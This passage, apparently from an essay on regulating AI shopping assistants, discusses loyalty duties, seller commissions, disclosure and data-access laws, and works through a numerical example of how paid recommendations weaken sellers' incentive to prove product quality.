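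One objection is that "best interests" is vague. It is fairly clear what a loyal pension adviser should do, but a shopper looking for a sofa may care about price, comfort and how it was made, and may not have told the agent which matters most. A duty not to take undisclosed payments from sellers would be easier to apply than a duty to choose the best sofa.

Another objection is that payments from sellers keep assistants free. At a 4% commission, a household that spends $5,000 a year through its agent brings in $200, or about $17 a month. Some people would rather accept biased advice than pay that themselves. However, sellers presumably recover much of the $200 from shoppers through higher prices.

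The duty would also be hard to enforce through individual complaints. Assistants often change their recommendations when asked the same question twice, so one bad choice does not prove a breach. The test with payments switched off for half of the requests would avoid this problem, if the regulator had the legal power to order it.

Requiring disclosure is cheaper and leaves the choice to the shopper. Genasci Smith and colleagues consider it useful but insufficient, because it only helps people who have the time and skill to judge it and another assistant to switch to. Shoppers also can't see the products that the agent rejected. Requiring companies to publish their commissions in a form that software can read might reduce part of this problem, because independent reviewers could then compare assistants. Reviewers couldn't do that from a notice on every page saying "we may earn a commission."

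Rights of access govern what the agent may see. Van Loo favours laws that make dominant companies share data with the tools consumers choose, combined with higher duties on those tools. One precedent is California's 2018 privacy law, which lets people get their data in machine-readable form and pass it to someone else. Another is the requirement in the EU and the UK that banks let licensed apps see a customer's account if the customer agrees. A 2025 British law allows ministers to create similar schemes in other industries, covering product and price information as well as customers' own data.

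Shops have a reasonable objection to open access. Amazon pays to collect reviews and handle returns, and it would have less reason to do so if agents read the reviews and then bought elsewhere. Regulators could let shops charge agents a small fee per page, like the tiny payments proposed for sellers' evidence, but they would then have to stop a dominant shop from setting the fee high enough to block agents. Security is easier to handle, since the banking rules show that licensing can separate approved apps from others. Van Loo also discusses the broader criticism that evidence of such laws succeeding is limited so far.

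### When a seller can buy the recommendation

Paid recommendations reduce what sellers gain by proving that their products are good. Suppose two companies make power banks, one better than the other, and each earns $10 per sale. A thousand people ask the same assistant for a power bank. Without evidence the assistant can't tell the two apart, so each company gets 500 buyers. A $3,000 laboratory test would prove which is better, and the assistant would then recommend that one whenever it chooses on merit. But the assistant's owner sells some of the recommendations to the highest bidder, so the test wins the better company fewer buyers.

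| Share of recommendations for sale | Extra earnings from proving quality | After paying for the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 20% | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 40% | $3,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $2,000 | −$1,000 |

Once the owner sells more than 40% of the recommendations, the better company stops testing. The assistant then has no evidence for its unpaid recommendations, so they are no better than chance. The company probably puts the money it saves on the test into bidding. Each company would pay up to $10 for a buyer, so if the assistant's owner sells 60% of the recommendations, it could collect nearly $6,000, and the winning bidder would keep almost nothing.

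According to one economic argument, bidding favours good products because their sellers get repeat customers and can afford to pay more, but this depends on buyers coming back. In the simulated market with warrants, an honest high-quality sale earned $4 and passing off a low-quality unit earned $6, so a dishonest seller could outbid an honest one for a single sale. If each satisfied buyer returned for two more units, the honest sale would be worth $12 and the honest seller would win. Power banks and kettles are closer to the single-sale case, since most people buy one and don't need another for years.

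An assistant that sells recommendations could accept bids only from sellers who stake a warrant on their claims. A dishonest seller who expected a challenge would lose $2 on each unit in that market, so it would have no profit to bid with.
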